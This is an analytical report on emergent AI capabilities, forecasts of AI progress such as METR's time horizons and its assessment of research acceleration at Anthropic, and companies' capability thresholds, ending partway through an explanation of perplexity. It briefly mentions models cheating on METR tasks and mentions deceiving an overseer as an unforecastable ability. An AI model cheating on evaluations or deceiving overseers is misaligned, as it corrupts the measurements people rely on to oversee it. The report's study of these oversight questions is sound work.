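In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each size of network with 200 different seeds. A seed is a number that determines the network's random starting values and can also affect the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that had learned to handle longer numbers and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. The groups remained separate when the researchers used a continuous measure of error instead of counting perfect answers.

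As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 0%, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises by 18 points at each step. But a company that trains one model of each size might get scores of 0, 0, 90, 90 and 90, and conclude that the ability appears only from the third size up. With other random seeds, it could have found a different threshold, or a model that failed after a smaller one had succeeded. Companies can rarely afford to repeat a large training run to check.

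There was also a real threshold at three layers, where successful runs abruptly began to appear. Networks had to be much larger before most runs succeeded, so a single run at each size would probably have given too high a minimum size.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset part of it to new random values 80 times and trained it further each time on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With 5% exam questions in the mix, most runs scored close to zero. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, and with more than 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. Guessing gives 25%, so a score of zero means that the model was failing to answer in the required format. The two groups therefore differed largely in whether they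 had learned the format, which matters much less than knowing the answers.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear during training. The study used ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, a public set of language models with versions saved throughout training. One test required models to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. Every run of the two largest sizes did, on average earlier than the smaller models, but at different times. In the plotted example, the probability assigned to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version and the next.

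The leap came when the models learned which earlier words to draw on, a choice made by parts of the model called attention heads. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from just after the leap and put them into the version from just before it, and the earlier version gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the change in attention produced the leap, and that the leap wasn't an artifact of the scoring. But the abilities were very simple, and the largest of these models had 410 million parameters.

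### How well researchers can predict these abilities

Snell and colleagues found a way to use weaker models to estimate what a future model will be able to do before anyone trains it. They fine-tuned the weaker models, giving them extra training on the task in question. Fine-tuned models began to do better than guessing at a higher loss, so weaker models could show the ability, and more fine-tuning examples raised that loss further. The researchers fitted a curve to this relationship and extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave them an estimate of the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

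"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" fine-tunes smaller models on a task to predict when larger models will be able to do it without fine-tuning. It tested this method on four benchmarks where stronger models had already shown emergence. Each prediction was within 0.1 of the pretraining loss at which the ability appeared, and in some cases the method needed only models trained with a quarter of the computation. That warning is useful, but it covers only a fourfold increase in computation, and PaLM's success on a test of word meanings came after a tenfold increase. The method also requires training examples for the task, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

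Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when induction would appear within a training run. A model capable of induction that has seen B follow A earlier in a text predicts B when A comes up again. Before models can do this, they usually develop an attention head that looks at the previous token. Howe trained 30 small networks with identical settings and different seeds, and induction appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 steps. The previous-token head gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the time needed for induction to appear. The best rule based on training loss gave only 50 steps.

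Howe then tested the rule on new networks without changing it further. For each network, the rule gave a 300-step range in which the ability should appear, about a sixth of the spread between the original runs. The ability appeared within the range in all ten networks of a wider design, and in nine out of ten trained on a different artificial language. Howe also trained ten networks that could never learn induction, using a language in which the previous-token head was useful for something else. The rule gave a false alarm for all ten. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required a small improvement in behaviour.

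The gap between the warning and the ability also varied with the training settings. Halving the learning rate, for example, more than doubled it. Howe found that the warning came fairly consistently at about 84% of the training time needed for the ability to appear, and a rule based on that share passed a further test on five new networks. These are the most precise forecasts of this kind, but they cover only two-layer networks and an ability whose precursor researchers had known for years. Nobody has a list of precursors for writing malicious software or deceiving an overseer.

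Forecasting is less advanced for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on programming puzzles in a language they had invented. At first it solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions achieved nothing because the model never produced one. The researchers therefore first gave credit for each check that a program passed, then switched to rewarding complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. It then improved abruptly until it solved nearly all of them.

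Each training step involved 768 attempts. A success rate of 0.1% therefore gives less than one success per step on average, compared with about eight at 1% and 77 at 10%. Each improvement gives the model more successes to learn from, which may be why the change was so fast. The partial-credit score didn't predict when the change would come. When the researchers trained on partial credit alone, that score levelled off after about 100 steps, while the model still solved almost no complete puzzles.

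*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) looked for the point in pre-training at which reinforcement learning starts to work, using successive saved versions of the language model OLMo-2. Early versions hardly improved, but later ones improved a great deal. The timing differed sharply between tasks. After pre-training on 462 billion tokens, reinforcement learning could bring the model to 97.5% on a lookup task but only 8.5% on maths word problems. A company could run short trials like these to find out whether a model is ready to learn a dangerous skill, but it would have to test each skill separately. Neither study predicted when a jump would happen, so there is no counterpart yet to Howe's forecasts for reinforcement learning.

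### From one task to general capability

A model can suddenly gain an ability on one task without a jump in general capability. If a model went from 0% to 100% on one of 41 benchmarks and stayed the same on the rest, its average would rise by 2.4 points. Abilities that appear suddenly but at different times can add up to smooth progress. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5, the runs' exam scores split into two groups, but their losses on the training text formed a single smooth cluster. Sudden learning can also be narrow. When Sun and colleagues trained models on programs that simulate bouncing balls, the skill carried over to harder versions and to combinations of familiar problems, but poorly to problems that needed a new kind of solution.

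General capability could still jump if many abilities arrived together, as the comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggests they might. Du and colleagues found a common threshold at a loss of 2.2, which is the closest thing to evidence for this. But the four sets of questions that showed it amount to two kinds of test, each in two languages, and scores rose gradually after the models passed the threshold. Eight other sets showed no threshold.

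An all-or-nothing metric may be the right one for a real task because, as Snell and colleagues point out, the measure people care about may itself be discontinuous. For example, a program may be useful only if it works. Suppose a job has ten steps and any mistake ruins it. As a system's reliability at each step rises smoothly from 80% to 99%, the share of jobs it completes rises from about one in nine to nine in ten, and an employer may stop checking its work. The system could then have crossed a capability threshold, meaning a level where consequences change in kind. To anticipate this, the employer would have to measure individual steps as well as finished jobs.

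The consequences of failure also matter. If an attacker using the weaker system to break into a computer can retry without being noticed, 20 attempts at 11% each give about a 90% chance of at least one success, almost the same as one attempt by the stronger system. A test that counted only first attempts would show a large difference between the two systems. A developer testing for dangerous abilities therefore needs to allow as many attempts as a real attacker could make.

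## The measured pace of AI development and the forecasts it tests

Experiments on small networks show how an ability arrives, but they do not measure how fast the strongest models are improving. Researchers measure that mainly with METR's time horizon and with capabilities indices such as those of Epoch AI and Anthropic. In 2026 the strongest models began to exceed the range these measures cover. METR also gained access to one company's internal records that year.

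### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It estimates a model's time horizon in four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with the same instructions as the people.
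3. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model cheated, and rescore them.
4. METR fits a curve that falls from near 100% success to near 0% as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%.

Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon, and each doubling of a task's length halves its odds of success. It succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 11% of sixteen-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which would be 30 minutes for this model.

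METR times people who have never seen the project before, so they probably take longer than someone who works on it every day. METR therefore compares a two-hour horizon to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. Models did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

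### The trend, and why the tasks ran out

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. By August 2025 the pace had picked up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months and reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially in November.

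A single model is a poor guide to whether the trend has changed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, despite this jump, Opus 4.6 was only slightly above the trend at 50% success, well within the margin of error, and roughly on the trend at 80%.

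The margin of error is wide because METR has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) introduced a revised set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Even so, the new set reduced the top of the range for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate to estimate its horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. If each doubling of length again halves the odds of success, a model that succeeds on 85% of sixteen-hour tasks has a horizon of 91 hours. The horizon is 144 hours at 90% and 304 hours at 95%. Because there are so few long tasks, two or three results could triple the estimate. The estimate also depends more on how the curve is fitted. In March, METR (2026) described correcting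 a mistake in the fit, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could have made progress look too fast when models were in that easier range. It doesn't explain the fast pace since GPT-5, which already had a horizon of more than two hours in August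 2025.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, such as designing new tests of AI for METR's staff to grade. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the models' tests useful, and models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These grades are not a continuous scale, so they don't show whether models' judgement is improving as fast as their programming. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

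### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It scored about 161 on the company's capabilities index, two months after Opus 4.6 had scored about 153. The index had been rising by 15.7 points a year, so the eight-point gain equalled about six months of progress at the earlier rate. Since only two months had passed, the discontinuity was about four months. That is far below AI Impacts' cut-off, but it is about as long as time horizons take to double.

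Extra computing power could account for a step of this size. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index. If the two indices have similar units, doubling the computing power used in training should add about as much, because more efficient software has the same effect as more chips. Mythos Preview scored about 5.4 points above the trend, which is equivalent to 1.2 doublings, or 2.3 times the expected computing power. Mythos also replaced Opus as Anthropic's largest family of models, and larger models generally need more computing power to train.

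If computing power were the whole explanation, progress should have returned to its old pace after Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a step at Mythos and no other change. He argues that the company's unreleased models rule out this reading, because their scores kept climbing faster than the old trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the same scores and found that they also fit a substantial jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. There are too few models to distinguish this from a change of pace alone.

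The index could also have exaggerated the step. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so eight points near the top of a scale may represent more or less improvement than eight points lower down. As models approach full marks on the older benchmarks, their index scores also depend more on the few hard benchmarks that remain. The obvious cross-check, METR's time horizon, stopped working well just as Mythos Preview arrived.

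A modest jump followed by faster progress is the most plausible reading. A larger model probably explains part of the jump. The quirks of the index make the size of the jump uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all the progress since, because the same distortion would have to benefit every later model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made the scores of the unreleased models public. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

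METR compared how fast Anthropic's index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Estimate | Recent pace, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

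On the main estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the earlier pace. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. The confidence interval allows for chance variation in the scores but not for the choice of method, which is why the third row of the table extends almost down to no acceleration.

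METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores implied, in which case the company has accelerated less than it seems. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The second explanation would mean that more of the apparent acceleration is real.

The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Two straight lines best predicted later scores, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. They first appeared in 2024, so METR's earlier period combines slower months before their arrival with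 faster months after it. Some of the apparent doubling could therefore date from their arrival and not from October 2025.

Epoch AI's fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training for those conditions. The other three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's estimate has the same limitation, and its staff are uncertain how benchmark scores relate to wider ability.

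METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times what it was, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. If the true figure is 1.4, AI would account for about 0.3 of the extra 0.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

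Outsiders can check the claim about causes much less thoroughly than the claim about pace. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it left out, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anyone can use the published scores to dispute the index, but the 80% rests largely on METR's judgement.

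METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed several problems. Anthropic cancelled a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. That gives it a reason to be gentle with companies, so its statements about how much was missing are more credible. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

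### Why more code is not proportionally more research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This does not mean that they did eight times as much research. Suppose a project takes ten days, five spent coding and five spent reading, planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes coding eight times faster, the project takes about 5.6 days, so a researcher can finish about 1.8 times as many projects. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could only double their output.

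This calculation assumes that every project needs the same amount of code. If that were so, Anthropic's staff would have had to finish eight times as many projects to produce eight times as much code. Something else must have changed. AI may have sped up the other half of the work, researchers may be using far more code per project, or a typical line of code may be worth less than before.

In July METR (2026) calculated what the eightfold figure would imply if new code is as good and as concise as the old. Under several standard economic models, each researcher's output would more than double. In one of these models, people can partly replace other work with code, for example by running ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. If coding took up half their time before AI, output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code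 yields about 2.8 times the output. METR's estimate does not count faster work on tasks other than coding, which would raise it, and it would be too high if the new code is longer or worse than the old.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, from doubled progress back to the help researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

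1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better software. If each used to contribute half and only software has sped up, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
2. Improving software takes experiments as well as researchers. If both matter equally and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much research labour.
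3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of help needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough guess for the present is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, close to Cotra's guess. The eightfold rise in code suggests a much smaller one. By Cotra's first two steps, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done would improve software about 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress would be only 1.3 to 1.5 times its old pace. That fits METR's figure of 1.4 better than its figure of 1.9. The staff reports and the rise in code could be reconciled if AI also speeds up planning and analysis, or if it has become much more useful since the spring. Cotra's second step also depends on how far researchers can make up for scarce chips, the same unknown that makes the growth models uncertain.

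Direct measurements of how AI tools affect individual programmers have changed quickly. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced developers worked on open-source software, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that newer models speed developers up, but METR could no longer say by how much.

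The follow-up trial failed partly because the tools had improved. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Losing the people and tasks that gained most from AI would make the measured benefit too small. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who was willing to join. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could say how long any one task had taken.

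METR turned to a survey instead, and in May METR (2026) reported that the typical respondent thought AI made them about three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their team. The two figures can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Making a chart in five minutes instead of an hour is a twelvefold gain in speed, but it adds little value if the chart was never worth an hour. The value figures are therefore better evidence about research progress, though METR doubts those too.

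Surveys inside AI companies have had further problems. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also cited its earlier finding that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. The same caution applies to the informal reports of a twelvefold gain.

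### Forecasts against the record

Recent forecasts of the pace have been both too fast and too slow. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Companies did expand it, but GPT-5 reached only two hours and 17 minutes, and no very large jump occurred. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. METR's main estimate of the speed-up is well above that range, though its lowest alternative analysis is below it.

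Cotra's forecast for 2026 also proved too low. In January, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 to allow for recent acceleration, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts that Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours within weeks. METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody can score the forecast exactly.

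*METR Time Horizons* attributed the tenfold annual growth to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once such training made up a sizable part of companies' spending on computing. The reasoning is plausible, since a company that raises such training from 1% to 50% of its computing budget cannot make the same increase again. METR's November results show no slowdown so far, at least on tasks that a computer can check, but the forecast's deadline is still more than a year away.

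*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, looks either too slow or much too fast, depending on the measure. Mowshowitz judges that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the forecast's timeline. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks AI can do in real workplaces are far shorter than the forecast requires.

Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how well their models do on internal work. He estimates that on 1 September 2026 the leading models would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on tasks like METR's. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about twelve and nine minutes. When he instead compares each company's figure with that company's own model, the gaps are 33-fold and 41-fold. The horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 and 114 times too long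 by the same comparison.

The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from a capabilities index because METR's tasks couldn't measure models that strong. Part of the gap comes from the kind of work employees assign, some of which is vague, depends on things the model hasn't been told, or can't be done at all. If 15% of assigned tasks are impossible, the model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Assuming each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, this alone would make the 80% horizon a quarter as long, which explains only a small part of the 133-fold gap.

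Naam's evidence on growth is harder to explain by a difference in the kind of task. If that difference stayed constant, it would lower every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short record, and Anthropic has published nothing comparable. Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the others.

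The two verdicts on *AI 2027* are compatible. A research team can speed up a great deal even if someone still has to check its AI systems' work every few minutes, as long as the systems do many short tasks very fast. This fits METR's finding that AI does not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training. It also means that fast research is not a sign that AI can run long projects unsupervised. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* projected that AI agents might match human researchers on hard projects lasting months in under a decade if trends continued. Nothing in the workplace data yet shows that they are close to this.

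The boldest current forecasts assume that the acceleration will compound. Cotra calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The index offers an early test because its rise has recently sped up from about 15 points a year to about 29. If the acceleration is compounding, the rate should keep climbing during 2027, whereas a steady 29 points a year would suggest a one-time increase.

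## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies have to decide how to respond to faster research before anyone knows whether the acceleration will compound. Several have tried to make part of that decision in advance by setting capability thresholds in their safety policies. Each threshold is a level of ability or a pace of research at which the company should have new safeguards in place. The company can change a threshold by publishing a new version of its policy.

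*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose policies cover AI that improves AI. It quotes Google DeepMind's worry about the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". On this view, the main danger of faster research is what it might produce before anyone is ready.

### How three companies word the threshold

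Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research in either of two ways. It could have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or AI capabilities could improve at double the baseline pace, subject to these conditions:

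1. Anthropic observes the doubling or expects it.
2. The pace is double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
3. Automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
4. Even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

The last condition would exclude a temporary growth spurt that was about to level off.

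OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, each have two levels for AI research.

| Policy | Threshold | What the company should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Either of the two conditions above | Record and monitor critical AI development, and assess its models' alignment systematically |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Meet a high standard of security |
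| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until adequate safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, with a model's help | Protect the model from theft, and review the case for its safety before large-scale internal use |
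| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with tighter security |

OpenAI's Critical level requires a much larger speed-up than Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling of the pace. If a generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024, Anthropic's threshold corresponds to ten weeks and OpenAI's to four, so a company could pass Anthropic's and still be far short of OpenAI's.

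Anthropic plans a level of monitoring it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which AI would search records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. It also wants its own testers to find more ways round its safeguards than all the outsiders in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. It lists stricter measures separately, as recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

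The wording has changed several times. In 2024, Anthropic's threshold would be met if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or if effective computing power grew as much in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Anthropic estimated its average growth at roughly 35-fold a year, so meeting the threshold would take more than a thousandfold growth in one year. The present version requires the ability to replace every researcher, which is a much higher bar than replacing a junior one.

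Version 3 of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1. Version 3.4 describes the two as "not the same idea". Cotra roughly estimates that doubling the pace of progress now takes about ten times as much research labour, so Anthropic would have crossed a threshold for productivity much sooner than one for progress.

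### Anthropic's risk reports and its November declaration

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already mastered most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey did little to support it.

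The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would have been the same whether all 16 respondents put the chance at 40% or at zero. Five initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on the alarming answers can bias a survey even when no one is pressured.

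METR also objected that ruling out full automation was not enough. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up dramatically. METR accepted, based on evidence from outside the report, that the risk was very low. This evidence included its own tests and the months Opus 4.6 had been in public use without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR suggested that future surveys include an option such as "<1% chance", and it asked for earlier signals of progress, such as algorithmic efficiency.

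Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought that figure more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

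METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

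Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so its next statements came in documents for investors. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had occurred before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra took this to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

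On 9 November, in the system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading. There is good reason to let expectations count, since benchmark scores show faster research only after it has happened, and a company that waits for them may add its safeguards too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Its redactions also kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement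 in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

An admission is usually more credible than other claims because it tends to hurt whoever makes it. This one is harder to interpret, since people about to buy shares in an AI company might welcome the news that its research is speeding up.

### A fixed line on a rising curve

A model doesn't change in any important way when the pace of research rises from 1.97 to 2 times the baseline, and nobody can measure the pace that precisely. Suppose a company's true pace rises steadily from 1.5 times the baseline at the start of January to 2.5 times at the end of December, passing 2 at the end of June. If any estimate can be wrong by 0.4 in either direction, the company might first estimate a pace of 2 in early February, when the true figure is 1.6, or not until late November, when it is 2.4. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, is wider than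 the range of error in this example.

The baseline rate is uncertain too. Anthropic's capabilities index has lately risen by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before, a ratio of 1.93. If the earlier rate had been 14, the ratio would have been 2.07, which is above the threshold.

Published estimates have also varied. The leading indicator in the August report implied a speed-up of 1.97. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's findings. Mowshowitz also gives a figure of about 1.7 for a Haiku model. These figures come from different methods, so they don't show that research slowed in between. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

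The same model can look like a small or a large step depending on the measure. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, was 1.5 points ahead on the capabilities index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, lower than the older Mythos Preview's 54.8%, while Model 2 scored 62.8%, a big improvement on both.

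A policy could allow for all this by counting the threshold as met as soon as the company can't rule it out. In the example above, the company would act when its estimate reached 1.6. An accurate estimate would reach that level in early February, nearly five months before the true crossing, and even the lowest possible estimate would reach it by the end of June. The company would often act early but never late, provided its errors stayed within 0.4. Under such a rule, Anthropic's private view in August that it had plausibly passed a factor of 2 would have been enough to satisfy the pace part of the threshold, three months before it declared the threshold met.

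### Perplexity as a shared limit

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits that would apply to every leading developer. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that companies would agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit over time. To go past each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

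Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text continues with four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4.

1. Multiplied together, these come to 1/256.
2. The fourth root of 1/256, which is their geometric average, is 1/4.
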